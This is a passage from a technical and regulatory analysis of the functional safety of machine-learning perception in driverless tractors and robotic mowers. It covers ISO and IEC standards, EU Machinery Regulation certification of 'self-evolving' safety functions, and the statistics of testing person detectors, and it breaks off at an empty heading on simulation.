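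ISO 25119 is the farm counterpart of ISO 13849 and has its own agricultural performance levels. Its first part, ISO (2018), covers tractors, self-propelled ride-on machines and the implements that tractors carry or pull. Read literally, this scope excludes a small weeding robot with no seat, unless it counts as a tractor. A driver who notices that a circuit has failed can often stop the tractor some other way. *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (Happich, Grever and Schöning, 2025) lists the role of functional safety without a driver on board among the main questions the industry still has to answer.

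The requirement applies to the whole path from the sensor to the brakes, and the sensor is the hardest part to get to the required level. ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, requires level e for collision avoidance in the type of robot closest to a field robot. If sensors cannot reach that level, the standard requires the designer to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. *Designing a perception system for safe autonomous operations in agriculture* (2019) set out to reach "at the least the lowest performance level", which is level a. That level allows at least 100 times as many dangerous failures as the level Bell needed.

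### When every part works

A performance insufficiency is a dangerous outcome from a system that has no fault but cannot perceive or decide well enough. For example, the software may not detect a child in the grass even though the camera is clean, the processor is working properly, and the brakes would respond at once.

Suppose a tractor with level e hardware comes across a person once every 100 hours and fails to detect one person in 1,000. In 10 million hours it would miss 100 people. Its hardware would have less than one dangerous failure in the same time, so even a correct hardware certificate would cover less than 1% of the danger.

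Duplicating the computer doesn't catch perception failures that occur without a component fault. If a network misses a child in an image, two processors running that network on the same image will both miss the child, and comparing their outputs will reveal no fault.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) attributes the difficulty of verifying perception to the difficulty of specifying it. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, implicitly assumes that developers can specify everything a system should do and then verify that it does it. But developers can only specify what a child looks like in every posture, crop and light by collecting examples. Perception therefore can't be fully verified against a specification, and testing it is always incomplete.

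ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses perception that fails without a fault in road vehicles. As Simkin (2021) summarises it, the danger can come from an insufficient specification or insufficient performance. A tractor's specification is insufficient if it doesn't require the machine to detect people lower than 30 cm. If it does and the network still misses them, the performance is insufficient.

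Developers who follow ISO 21448 look for conditions that make perception fail without a fault, such as low sun or a person in an unusual posture. They then improve the system or restrict where it may operate. A tractor, for example, might be restricted to crops shorter than 20 cm. Developers also test the system in the situations they have identified and in a wide range of others, to find dangers they had not thought of.

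ISO 21448 doesn't cover fields or gardens, but its method would suit both, and farm researchers have begun to use it. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) cites it alongside ISO 18497. An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a machine is designed to work, and these vary greatly between farm machines. Happich and colleagues point out that a harvester works surrounded by vegetation, while a tractor cultivating soil meets little of it, and that machines face dust in dry fields and mud and fog in wet ones. They found no standardised way to describe farm conditions.

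IEC TS 62998 is more directly useful, since it covers sensors that protect people and isn't limited to one industry. Meltebrink and colleagues say it helps evaluate a sensor system for the specific place where it will work. According to Happich and colleagues, the older IEC 61496 deals mostly with indoor industrial sensors, while TS 62998 is valuable for farms because it addresses outdoor use. The maker of a tractor or mower can apply it today, but still has to decide which postures and crops to test.

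At a workshop in early 2024, the industry groups VDMA and AEF, the latter focused on farm electronics, concluded that the test specifications in ISO 18497 were not enough to bring autonomous machines safely to market. A VDMA working group that followed is to test complete systems, including the software that interprets the sensor data.

### A proposal from 2016

Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft (2016), in *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures*, proposed a way to certify a farm robot's vision system without proving that its detection algorithm meets level e. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

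1. Functional safety standards govern whether a system functions reliably, and do not say how well it must detect things.
2. The draft of ISO 18497 would set a test of detection performance.
3. An algorithm is therefore acceptable if it performs as that draft proposes and its code follows MISRA, a set of guidelines for writing safe software in the C language.
4. Separate checks, running all the time, make sure that the camera and the software are working.

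They proposed this as a hypothesis and were discussing it with certification authorities. The idea is appealing because a small company could meet these conditions with ordinary engineering.

The researchers tested the fourth step on a stereo camera that turned pairs of images into a three-dimensional map. One check required each image to use at least 10% of the available brightness levels, with enough contrast between them. Another required the map to contain more than 900 points in the area where a white board with a black cross stood. The checks detected a fully covered lens, but neither detected a partly covered one. Mud often covers part of a lens on a farm, so the checks would need to improve, as the researchers acknowledged.

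The larger problem is that the third step assumes the code contains the rules the system uses to detect people. This is true of handwritten software. If the code reports anything taller than 30 cm, a reviewer can read that rule and see that it treats a seated person the same as a barrel of the same size. A successful test with the barrel is then good evidence that the system will also detect the person.

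The assumption fails for a trained network. TR 5469, reprinted in full as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), explains why. The code that runs a network is ordinary software, and engineers can check it by the usual methods. But what the network has learned is in its parameters, the numbers set during training, which are often too complex for anyone to understand or verify. Code with no faults can therefore run a network that detects only barrels and misses people.

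If a reviewer can't read the rule a detector uses, they have no reason to expect that a result with one target will carry over to another. In the barrel experiment, the detector found the barrel on every approach but none of the people. A much broader test, with many people in many postures, would address this problem, but nearly all the evidence that the detector works would then have to come from that test.

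Ingibergsson and colleagues were still right to separate reliability from detection performance. A tractor needs both, and their checks would catch some failures that a test in good conditions would miss.

### Standards on AI in safety functions

TR 5469 is the starting point for most current work on AI in functional safety. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it. Its main contribution is a scheme that classifies uses of AI by their role in the machine and how well engineers can verify them.

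The roles run from A to D. These would be typical cases on a driverless tractor:

- **A1:** a network decides whether to stop for a person.
- **A2:** a network checks the cameras for dirt, as a diagnostic within the safety system.
- **B:** engineers use AI only while developing the safety system.
- **C:** a network slows the tractor early when it detects someone, so that the safety system has to act less often. The risk would be acceptable even if the network failed.
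- **D:** a network identifies weeds and can't affect any safety function.

The technology falls into one of three classes. Existing standards are enough to develop and check Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For Class III, no known methods can show that the risk is low enough, so the scheme provides no way to use it except in role D. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III, a wide range that includes both models that can be checked with additional methods and models that no known method can show to be safe enough.

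In the report, much of the extra work for Class II concerns the data. Developers should check that the test data cover every dangerous situation in the risk assessment, with all its reasonable variations, and that small changes to the input don't change the result. They should also include rare but serious events, such as a tractor encountering a child lying in wheat, more often than they occur in reality.

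Fixing a weakness in a perception network is harder than fixing one in ordinary software. If engineers add pictures of crouching children to the training data, the retrained network may become worse at detecting adults on ladders, so they have to repeat the other tests as well as test the fix.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, whose three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. Developers are to use it with existing functional safety standards. The comment period for the examples closed in April 2026. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (October 2026) still listed TS 22440 as a committee draft and knew of no finished standard on AI in safety-critical systems.

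The car industry is further ahead. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers both faults and insufficient performance in AI for road vehicles. It addresses the system's whole life, from requirements and data to the final safety argument. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers analyse how the AI could go wrong and turn the results into new requirements for data, design and tests. They also have to monitor the system after it goes on sale. A tractor maker could adopt much of this, although ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover tractors in fields.

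| Document | Status in December 2026 | Farm and garden machines |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849 | Part 1 current since 2023; Part 2 under revision | Applies, but a standard for the particular machine takes precedence |
| ISO 25119 | Current; Part 3, on hardware and software, due for revision | Tractors and farm machines, not robotic mowers |
| ISO 21448 | Current since 2022 | Outside its scope, but the method is useful |
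| IEC TS 62998-1 | Published in 2019 | Usable for both |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | Usable for both, as guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Committee draft as of October | Potentially both, once published |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024; ISO listed proposals for two new parts in February 2026 | Outside its scope, but the method is useful |

### A separate safety channel

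TR 5469 recommends building a robust system around the AI over trying to improve only the AI itself. One option is a conventional backup that takes over, or switches the machine off, when a monitor detects a problem. Another is a supervising function, sometimes called a safety cage, that keeps the AI within fixed limits. A third is to run several different networks and choose between their outputs by vote. Designers can combine these options.

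A backup or a cage is attractive because engineers don't have to prove much about the learned controller. The controller can choose the route and speed, while a simpler channel, verified by the usual methods, overrides it at the limits of safe operation. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies the idea to cars, pairing an AI component that is hard to verify with a simpler monitor and a verified way of reaching a safe state.

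Flehmig and colleagues describe a design that works well, which pairs an AI system with a separate conventional shutdown system. The AI forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread inside a ship during refuelling, so the crew can act early. The conventional system shuts everything down when the hydrogen concentration reaches the level at which it can burn. The shutdown still works if the forecast is wrong, because it depends on a sensor reading and a known limit.

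Some dangers on a farm are easy to measure. A simple safety channel can cap a tractor's speed, stop it at the edge of its operating zone, or cut power to an implement when someone lifts a guard. The bumper and lift sensor on a robotic mower already work this way. They stop the mower regardless of its camera software's output, though they too can fail to detect a small hand.

No single sensor reading separates a child from tall grass. A simple lidar channel that stops the tractor for anything above 20 cm would protect the child but would also stop it for weeds. TR 5469 warns more generally that if the limits are too strict, the machine behaves like the limiter and the AI adds nothing. A lidar mounted higher, as on the Grillon, avoids stopping for weeds but misses the child.

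If the designer also puts a trained network in the safety channel, the channel is no longer simple, and the designer has to verify the second network with the same incomplete methods as the first. Flehmig and colleagues note that a conventional safety controller may be unable to handle image data reliably, which is presumably why the designer wanted a network.

A monitor that checks whether the images resemble the training data is more practical. It could slow the tractor in thick fog or when mud covers half the lens. It is much less likely to help with a child well hidden behind grass, because the image looks almost exactly like one of grass alone. TR 5469 also warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence.

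A manufacturer might try to avoid the problem by describing the learned detector as additional protection, which would put it in role C, and naming the lidar as the real safety function. This description is fair if the tractor, with the learned detector switched off, would still be acceptably safe around a person lying in the crop. If not, the detector is performing the safety function and belongs in role A1, whatever the manufacturer calls it.

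The separate channel therefore works well for only some farm work. On bare, level soil, a low-mounted lidar can stop the tractor for anything that sticks up, without training, although dust may cause false stops. In standing maize, the channel can keep the tractor slow enough to stop for a person who steps out of the next row. If the person is lying down, the tractor still depends on the network, or on someone having checked that the field is empty.

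## Legal certification of learned safety functions

From 20 January 2027, an independent body must examine certain machine-learning safety functions before a manufacturer can sell them in the European Union. The rule applies to functions with "self-evolving behaviour", but the law does not define that term, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a network that never changes after it leaves the factory, even if its training left it unable to detect people.

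### How European law gives standards their force

EU machinery law sets essential health and safety requirements that are binding but broad. For instance, manufacturers must design control systems "to prevent hazardous situations from arising", but this requirement includes no numerical targets. Those come from harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a machine built to that standard meets the requirements it covers.

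A manufacturer of robotic mowers may choose a force limit other than the standard's 260 newtons, but then has to show by other means that the mower meets the law. Authorities can still act against a mower that follows the standard and turns out to be dangerous.

Manufacturers certify most machines themselves. They assess the risks, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to see the machine first. For some products, manufacturers must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to assess those products. It can examine a sample of the design, approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or check every unit.

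The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces Directive 2006/42/EC in January 2027. It sets the procedure by type of product:

- **Annex I, Part A:** a notified body is compulsory. Two of the six categories concern machine learning.
- **Annex I, Part B:** manufacturers can certify the product themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The list includes chainsaws and protective devices that detect people.
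- **Everything else:** manufacturers certify the product themselves. Robotic mowers and most field robots belong here, apart from any learned safety system inside them that falls under Part A.

The Machinery Regulation excludes tractors covered by Regulation 167/2013, the EU's separate approval law for farm vehicles, but it does cover machinery mounted on them. Regulation 167/2013 applies only to tractors designed to reach at least 6 km/h. The Grillon weeding robot has a top speed of 4.3 km/h, so it would come under the Machinery Regulation. A driverless version of an ordinary tractor would probably need vehicle approval instead.

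### Rules for autonomous mobile machinery

The Machinery Regulation gives manufacturers of autonomous mobile machinery two ways to protect bystanders, and requires both where the risk assessment shows they are necessary. The machine can work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or it can carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. A robotic mower will normally need the detection devices, because a boundary wire doesn't keep children off the lawn. It is unclear whether a bumper is enough, since it detects a child only on contact. The rule covers cats, but it covers hedgehogs only if hitting one would also endanger a person, a domestic animal or the machine's safe operation.

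Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function, which lets a person receive information and alerts remotely. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and while the protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not operate.

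These are good rules for a tractor-sized machine because they prohibit remote restarts with only a forward view. The control system must also perform the safety functions itself, so a manufacturer can't rely on the supervisor to brake in time.

The Regulation's supervision rules fit a mower less well. An owner at work could not start the mower from a phone without seeing the lawn. But the Regulation also allows automatic machines to start on their own if this creates no hazard, so a timer could apparently start the same mower with nobody watching. The words "where relevant" may mean that a mower needs no supervisory function.

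### Three kinds of network

One of the two machine-learning categories in Part A covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. Both apply only to components or systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure a safety function.

Intertek (2025) notes that the missing definition has caused considerable debate. The company argues that training is a form of evolution, whose results appear when the machine operates. It therefore expects most machine-learning components to need the stricter treatment, even those that stop learning after training. Intertek sells certification, so it would benefit from this broad reading.

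Under the narrower reading, behaviour evolves only if it can change after sale. The table applies both readings to a network built into a robotic mower to perform a safety function.

| Network | Only changes after sale count | Training also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the factory | Manufacturer's own declaration | Notified body |
| Updated by the manufacturer each month | Probably the manufacturer's own declaration | Notified body |
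| Adapts in the owner's garden | Notified body | Notified body |

The wording of the Machinery Regulation favours the narrow reading, under which its rules on self-evolving behaviour don't cover a frozen network. Manufacturers must assess hazards that they can foresee, when they put the machine on the market, as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which implies that the evolution happens later. The broad reading, which covers frozen networks, fits the law's purpose better, because a frozen network can miss a child for reasons that nobody can find in its code.

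The narrow reading also, oddly, treats a detector sold separately differently from one developed in-house. A company that sells a frozen person detector as a separate protective device falls under Part B and would probably need a notified body, because EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French account of the new rules, reports that no harmonised standards on AI are yet available under the Regulation. A mower manufacturer that develops the same detector in-house could apparently certify it without a notified body.

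When the manufacturer's engineers update the network each month, its behaviour is hard to describe as *self*-evolving. The Regulation's rules on "substantial modification" cover only changes that the manufacturer did not plan, so they do not apply to these updates. The manufacturer remains responsible for each version and must enable logging of the safety software versions for five years after upload.

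If a notified body must approve the network, monthly updates become expensive. A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). A manufacturer releasing monthly updates could produce about 60 versions in that time, and any change that might affect compliance would need further approval. A notified body could instead approve the manufacturer's system for designing and testing updates, which would avoid a new certificate for each version but require more trust in the manufacturer.

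The mower that adapts in the garden is the clearest case. If it keeps stopping for a dark shape beside the fence and the owner keeps restarting it, it could learn to ignore the shape. It might then fail to stop for a child in a dark coat. On either reading, a notified body would have to examine this system. The Machinery Regulation also requires the control system to prevent the machine from changing its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while it is learning. If the mower learned only where the grass grows fastest, no safety function would be involved and the manufacturer could certify it alone.

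Independent examination has a limited scope even where it is compulsory. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises that when a system is built into a machine, the notified body should assess only that system, not the complete machine. An examiner could therefore approve a detector while the manufacturer alone checks whether the machine and its blades stop in time.

Official guidance has not settled the definition. The notified bodies' recommendations don't address it. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of the official guide, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions and were still working on the text about autonomous mobile machinery. The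 official guide will not be binding, so a court may eventually have to settle the definition.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, originally applied to machinery alongside the machinery rules, so the manufacturer of a mower with a high-risk AI system would have had to follow both. In 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the Act. The proposal's title, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), did not mention the Machinery Regulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, Germany's commission on occupational safety standards, describes the machinery change as a late addition that remained contentious for a long time.

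The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It stops most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

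For about a year and a half, manufacturers will work under the Machinery Regulation's general requirements, which will apply in full, but without these detailed AI requirements. EUROGIP points out that much depends on what the Commission eventually writes. Incident reporting could be especially valuable for robotic mowers because hospital records contain so little information about them.

The dispute over "self-evolving" also affects which safety components the new AI requirements cover. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if product law requires an independent body to assess the component or the product it belongs to. If that condition still holds in 2028, a frozen network that does not need a notified body's assessment under the narrow reading would also be exempt from the new AI requirements.

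Manufacturers may also be able to avoid the rules by how they describe a system. The Digital Omnibus defines a safety function by its intended purpose, and its introductory text lets the provider determine that purpose and excludes functions that serve only convenience. A mower company could claim that its camera is there to avoid damaging garden furniture and that the bumper is what protects people. But the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, so the company's description shouldn't be decisive if the mower needs the camera to protect a child. It is less clear whether a network that misses a child has "failed" if every part works.

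### Whether the mower and farm standards will count

Standards harmonised under the old Directive are not automatically harmonised under the new Regulation. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) show that officials had nearly finished comparing about 670 existing standards with the new requirements by April. The Commission planned to relist them, with restrictions where necessary, particularly for AI, but had not yet published its first list under the Regulation.

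The mower standard, EN 50636-2-107, is harmonised under the old Directive and seems likely to be harmonised again under the new Regulation. Restricting the new listing for AI would make sense, because the standard's tests don't show how well a network recognises people. Draft amendment A4 will probably have to qualify for listing under the Regulation, since the European Commission plans only one more batch of listings under the Directive.

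ISO 18497 is further from giving a presumption of conformity with the new Regulation. *STN EN ISO 18497-1* (Úrad pre normalizáciu, metrológiu a skúšobníctvo Slovenskej republiky, 2024), the European text of Part 1, has an annex that links it to the old Directive and grants the presumption only once the Official Journal cites the standard. The annex was not written to cover the new Regulation's rules on supervision and machine learning. Even if the Official Journal cites it, Part 1 sets no figure for how well a network must detect people. Manufacturers should check the Official Journal before relying on either standard after January.

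### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve the safety of a robotic mower before it goes on sale. Manufacturers mostly follow voluntary standards, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission acts mainly after a problem appears. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it within 24 hours, and the commission can then negotiate or order a recall. The commission announced the LawnBott recall only after a customer had been cut.

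Lawsuits encourage careful design, but someone usually has to get hurt first. Recalls work poorly when a neural network misses a child even though no component is faulty. Farm machines used at work fall mainly under workplace safety law, which places most duties on employers. States can set stricter rules, as California did with its operator rule.

Great Britain's machinery regulations date from 2008 and follow the old EU Directive, so manufacturers certify most machines themselves and no category covers machine learning. Great Britain also accepts the EU's CE mark. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 allows ministers to follow EU changes or depart from them. Northern Ireland applies EU product rules under its post-Brexit arrangements, so a mower that adapts in the garden will need a notified body's approval to be sold there but not in Great Britain, unless Great Britain changes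 its law.

### Whether an independent body should examine the network

Manufacturers choose the training data, the test targets and often the pass mark, and they lose money if the product fails. A parent can't repeat the tests. An outside examiner could ask for a record of every missed detection and use dummies the engineers have not seen. Examination would also protect careful companies from competitors who save money by testing less.

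Manufacturers object to the cost and delay. If each approval took a month, an update that improved detection of crouching children would reach gardens a month late. They also object to overlapping laws, and the Digital Omnibus largely addressed that complaint. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) reports that the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE applauded the change for machinery, while the consumer group BEUC complained that the wider deal weakened consumer protection.

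Industry groups also asked for more time before the new cybersecurity and AI provisions apply. According to IBF Solutions, the European Trade Union Confederation replied that companies that had not prepared for the cybersecurity rules since they were announced would not prepare if given more time.

Examiners have no agreed measure of how well a network must detect people, so a notified body might check the paperwork thoroughly and still approve a detector that misses anyone lying down. This is the manufacturers' best argument for certifying their own products. But manufacturers have no agreed measure either, and they have more reason to be lenient, so the solution is to write better tests rather than leave the decision to them.

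The stronger criticism of the EU rule is that it should not depend on whether a network evolves. A network that never changes can be just as dangerous as one that adapts, and is at least as likely to be what protects a child from a machine on sale today. A better rule would require examination whenever the machine would be unacceptably dangerous without the network.

The Commission can change the lists in Annex I, but it has to consider accident data, which are weakest for gardens. It told its expert group that the study it commissioned relies mainly on workplace accidents because the format of the European Injury Database was incompatible. Workplace figures would not include a toddler hurt on the family lawn. However, under the Machinery Regulation, uncertainty in the methods for assessing a new technology is enough to justify compulsory examination for a category with a serious inherent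 risk, so the Commission would not have to wait for a pattern of similar injuries.

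## How much evidence a learned controller needs in open land

Testing alone can't show that a learned controller is safe enough to work around bystanders in open land. The argument for this has four steps:

1. To claim that a machine is safe, its manufacturer needs an upper limit on how often it will miss people in use.
2. A test can set that limit only for the conditions it samples.
3. Nobody can sample all the conditions of open land.
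4. Testing alone therefore can't support the claim.

The argument holds because no manufacturer can draw a random sample of the encounters its machine will have. Many of them will happen on farms that haven't bought the machine yet, in crops it has never worked in. Engineers test where a farmer lets them, during working hours, with people who have agreed to take part, so hardly any of their tests will include a child asleep in barley. If a manufacturer could draw a random sample, it wouldn't need to list every condition, just as a pollster doesn't need a list of every kind of voter, because the sample would include conditions nobody had thought of, in roughly their true proportions.

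### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same probability p of missing a person at every encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters in a row without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n encounters without a miss, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three.

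Showing that a tractor misses fewer than one person in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. That miss rate corresponds to the 99.99% success rate in the draft of the first ISO 18497. If testers see one miss, they need about 47,000 encounters in total to support the same claim, and after two misses they need about 63,000. The barrel detector's 22 successful approaches show only that it would miss fewer than about one barrel in eight.

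The rule also applies to operating hours. Showing that a machine has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours takes about 3 million hours without such a failure, which is a year's work for 3,000 machines running 1,000 hours each. A tractor that meets one person every 100 hours would also take 3 million hours to reach the 30,000 encounters it needs.

Researchers on self-driving cars reached similar conclusions years ago. The research organisation RAND estimated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill people less often than human drivers do. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) discusses this figure, which is the best known. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a target of half the human rate and a safety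 factor of two, which gives about 844 million miles.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on the required confidence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives 30 million miles as the distance needed to match human drivers. At 30 miles an hour, that takes a million hours, and driving that long without a fatal accident would give only 63% confidence of meeting a target of one fatal accident per million hours. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) includes a multiplier of 9.21 for 99.99% confidence. With that multiplier in place of 3, the tractor would need about 92,000 encounters.

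Engineers usually know something about a system before they try it in the field, and Bayesian methods let them count that knowledge as evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* proposes a conservative version, which in one comparison reduces the required mileage from 275 million to 69 million, though the reduction is only as reliable as the prior knowledge. The method can also be stricter than others, requiring 10 to 20 times as many miles in an example with 43 deaths.

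None of these calculations allows for conditions that are missing from the test. A tractor whose detector misses everyone lying down but nobody else would pass a test of 30,000 encounters with people on their feet. If one in every 1,000 people it meets in use is lying down, its detector will miss people at ten times the rate the test appeared to rule out.

### Repeated seasons, updates and performance levels

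Encounters on farms are not independent either. If 300 farmworkers each meet a tractor 100 times, that makes 30,000 encounters, but a worker tends to wear the same jacket and do the same job each time. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of observations per person and r is the correlation between them. If m is 100 and r is 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 30,000 encounters are equivalent to only about 2,750 independent ones. They would show a miss rate below one in 900, rather than the one in 10,000 that 30,000 independent encounters would show. A second season on the same farm would add little evidence because it mostly increases m.

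Similar fields cause the same problem, and farmers make their fields more similar by adapting them to the machine. *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress* (Reichenberger, 2025) reports that experienced users of Deere's driverless tillage system redraw their field boundaries so that the tractor drives with the wind or against it. Otherwise debris blows in front of the cameras and stops the tractor. Operating hours from such farms are poor evidence of how the system will work in a new customer's first week.

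*Certified Control* (2021) points out that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier driving. If a manufacturer updated its tractors every month and each worked 1,000 hours a year, it would need 36,000 tractors to collect 3 million hours between updates.

Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines* reports that Deere's second-generation system detects objects up to 24 metres away, compared with 16 metres for the first, and lets machines drive 40% faster and pull implements twice as wide. Driving 40% faster nearly doubles the braking distance, so a safe record with the first generation is only weak evidence about the second.

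Discarding all earlier evidence after every update would be excessive. Engineers can run new software on stored recordings and check that it still detects everyone the old version detected. This works well for a small change to the network, but it can't show what a new camera would have recorded or whether a faster tractor would have stopped in time.

Each performance level in ISO 13849 corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Engineers demonstrate level e largely by calculating from the known failure rates of components such as relays and valves, not by running a machine for 30 million hours. A neural network has no comparable parts whose failure rates they could combine, so the levels don't provide a ready-made target for it.

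The number of misses per hour also depends on how often the machine meets people. A detector that misses one person in 10,000 will miss one per million hours on a tractor that meets someone every 100 hours, and 100 per million hours on an orchard robot that meets someone every hour. If these were component failures, the first rate would be on the border between levels c and d, and the second at the bottom of level a. Manufacturers should therefore report misses per encounter, and estimate separately how often encounters happen.

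### Restricting the conditions

A manufacturer can reduce the testing a machine needs by limiting where and when it may work. Five crops, four crop heights, five kinds of weather, four light levels, six human postures and three levels of dust make 7,200 combinations. If the machine may work only on bare soil, in dry weather and daylight, with little dust, only the six postures still vary. If each combination needed 30,000 encounters, the total number of encounters would fall from 216 million to 180,000.

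Happich and colleagues suggest reducing the number of tests further by equivalence partitioning, in which engineers group conditions that should give the same result and test one case from each group. This is reasonable for a bumper, but for a learned detector it is hard to know which conditions belong together, because two jackets that look alike to a person may produce different results.

Mirco Felske of the machinery maker CLAAS and colleagues propose a systematic way to describe the permitted conditions in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*. They start with a use case, such as cultivating a stubble field, and write down the conditions it covers. They then invent scenarios to look for gaps, using a model with seven layers:

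1. the shape and state of the field;
2. infrastructure and other fixed surroundings;
3. temporary changes, such as a construction site at the edge;
4. objects, including people, animals and other machines;
5. weather and light;
6. digital information, such as the planned route;
7. the farm work itself, which can change the other layers.

The first six come from a German project on automated driving. Felske and colleagues added the seventh because farm machines alter the place they work in. For instance, a combine harvester turns a standing crop into stubble as it drives, which changes what its sensors can detect.

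Each entry in the description is either restrictive, covering only what the manufacturer has listed, or permissive, covering everything the manufacturer has not excluded. A permissive entry for "tractor" covers tractors of every size and colour. Felske and colleagues recommend making the description as a whole restrictive and each entry in it permissive. A manufacturer that doesn't mention snow then excludes it, and one that lists "humans" without limits includes every human in every posture.

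In their cultivation example, the tractor could at first work anywhere in Europe, day or night, as long as there was no rain or snow and the stubble was no higher than 15 cm. Based on the scenarios, they excluded slopes steeper than 10%, frozen or snow-covered ground, and visibility below 50 metres. Collecting data on every environmental condition in Europe would have been too complex, so they narrowed the area to Germany.

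The simplified example also excludes people 2 metres tall or more, because the imagined software might classify them as trees. This shows a serious problem with restricting the conditions, since the exclusion limits what the manufacturer claims but doesn't keep tall people out of the field.

To be safe, the tractor must detect when it has left its domain and then stop. This is fairly easy for conditions it can measure directly, such as slope with a tilt sensor, location with satellite positioning, and rain with a rain sensor. But it can't detect that a tall person it has misclassified as a tree is outside its domain. If it could recognize the person, the exclusion would be unnecessary. Felske and colleagues mention such checks during operation only briefly.

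Even a measurable limit may be set in the wrong place. In *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage* (Kramer, 2026), a product manager at a Deere dealer explains that the tractor stops when dust covers about 70% of its cameras' view. Stopping there is sensible, but a buyer would also want to know how well the tractor detects people when dust covers 60%.

People are the hardest thing to exclude from the domain. In a second example, wheat harvesting, Felske and colleagues at first allowed people in the field only inside farm machines. After considering scenarios with a dog walker and a crowd of spectators, they concluded that nobody could effectively keep others out, so they added humans to the domain without further limits. Tests then have to vary people's skin tone, body size, clothing and behaviour. Restricting the weather and the crop makes this much easier, but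 the list of people and postures is still open-ended.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Felske and colleagues' process ends when nobody can think of another scenario that would change the description. A machine will eventually encounter something nobody thought of, so another approach is to have it stop when it detects an image unlike its training data. Biardeau and colleagues' model for finding obstacles in rapeseed is one example.

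Deere's first driverless tractor also stopped for objects it didn't recognise. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* reports that employees collected more than 200 million pairs of images in close to 20 states to train its model. But the tractor kept stopping for birds, because the engineers had not expected so many, according to DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023). Such a system should fail this way, since an unnecessary stop hurts nobody, but the stops also show that a very large image collection can lack something as common as birds.

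A check for unfamiliar images works less well when the image looks normal, as it does when a child is hidden in the crop. In March 2026, two delivery robots crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (GRASP Lab, University of Pennsylvania, 2026) explains that such robots have more trouble detecting clean glass than a dirty surface. A camera looking through clean glass records an ordinary street, so the check would probably not flag it.

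Showing that the check works also takes a lot of evidence. Suppose the main detector misses one person in 1,000, and engineers want a second system to catch 90% of those misses, leaving one in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, they need to see the second system catch 29 of the main detector's misses in a row. Finding 29 misses takes about 29,000 encounters, almost as many as testing both systems together would take.

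Engineers can find misses faster and more cheaply by staging hard cases, for instance by having volunteers crouch in different crops while the tractor is parked. This is worth doing, but the 90% would then apply to the cases the engineers chose, which may differ from those that occur on a farm.

### Simulation and model checking

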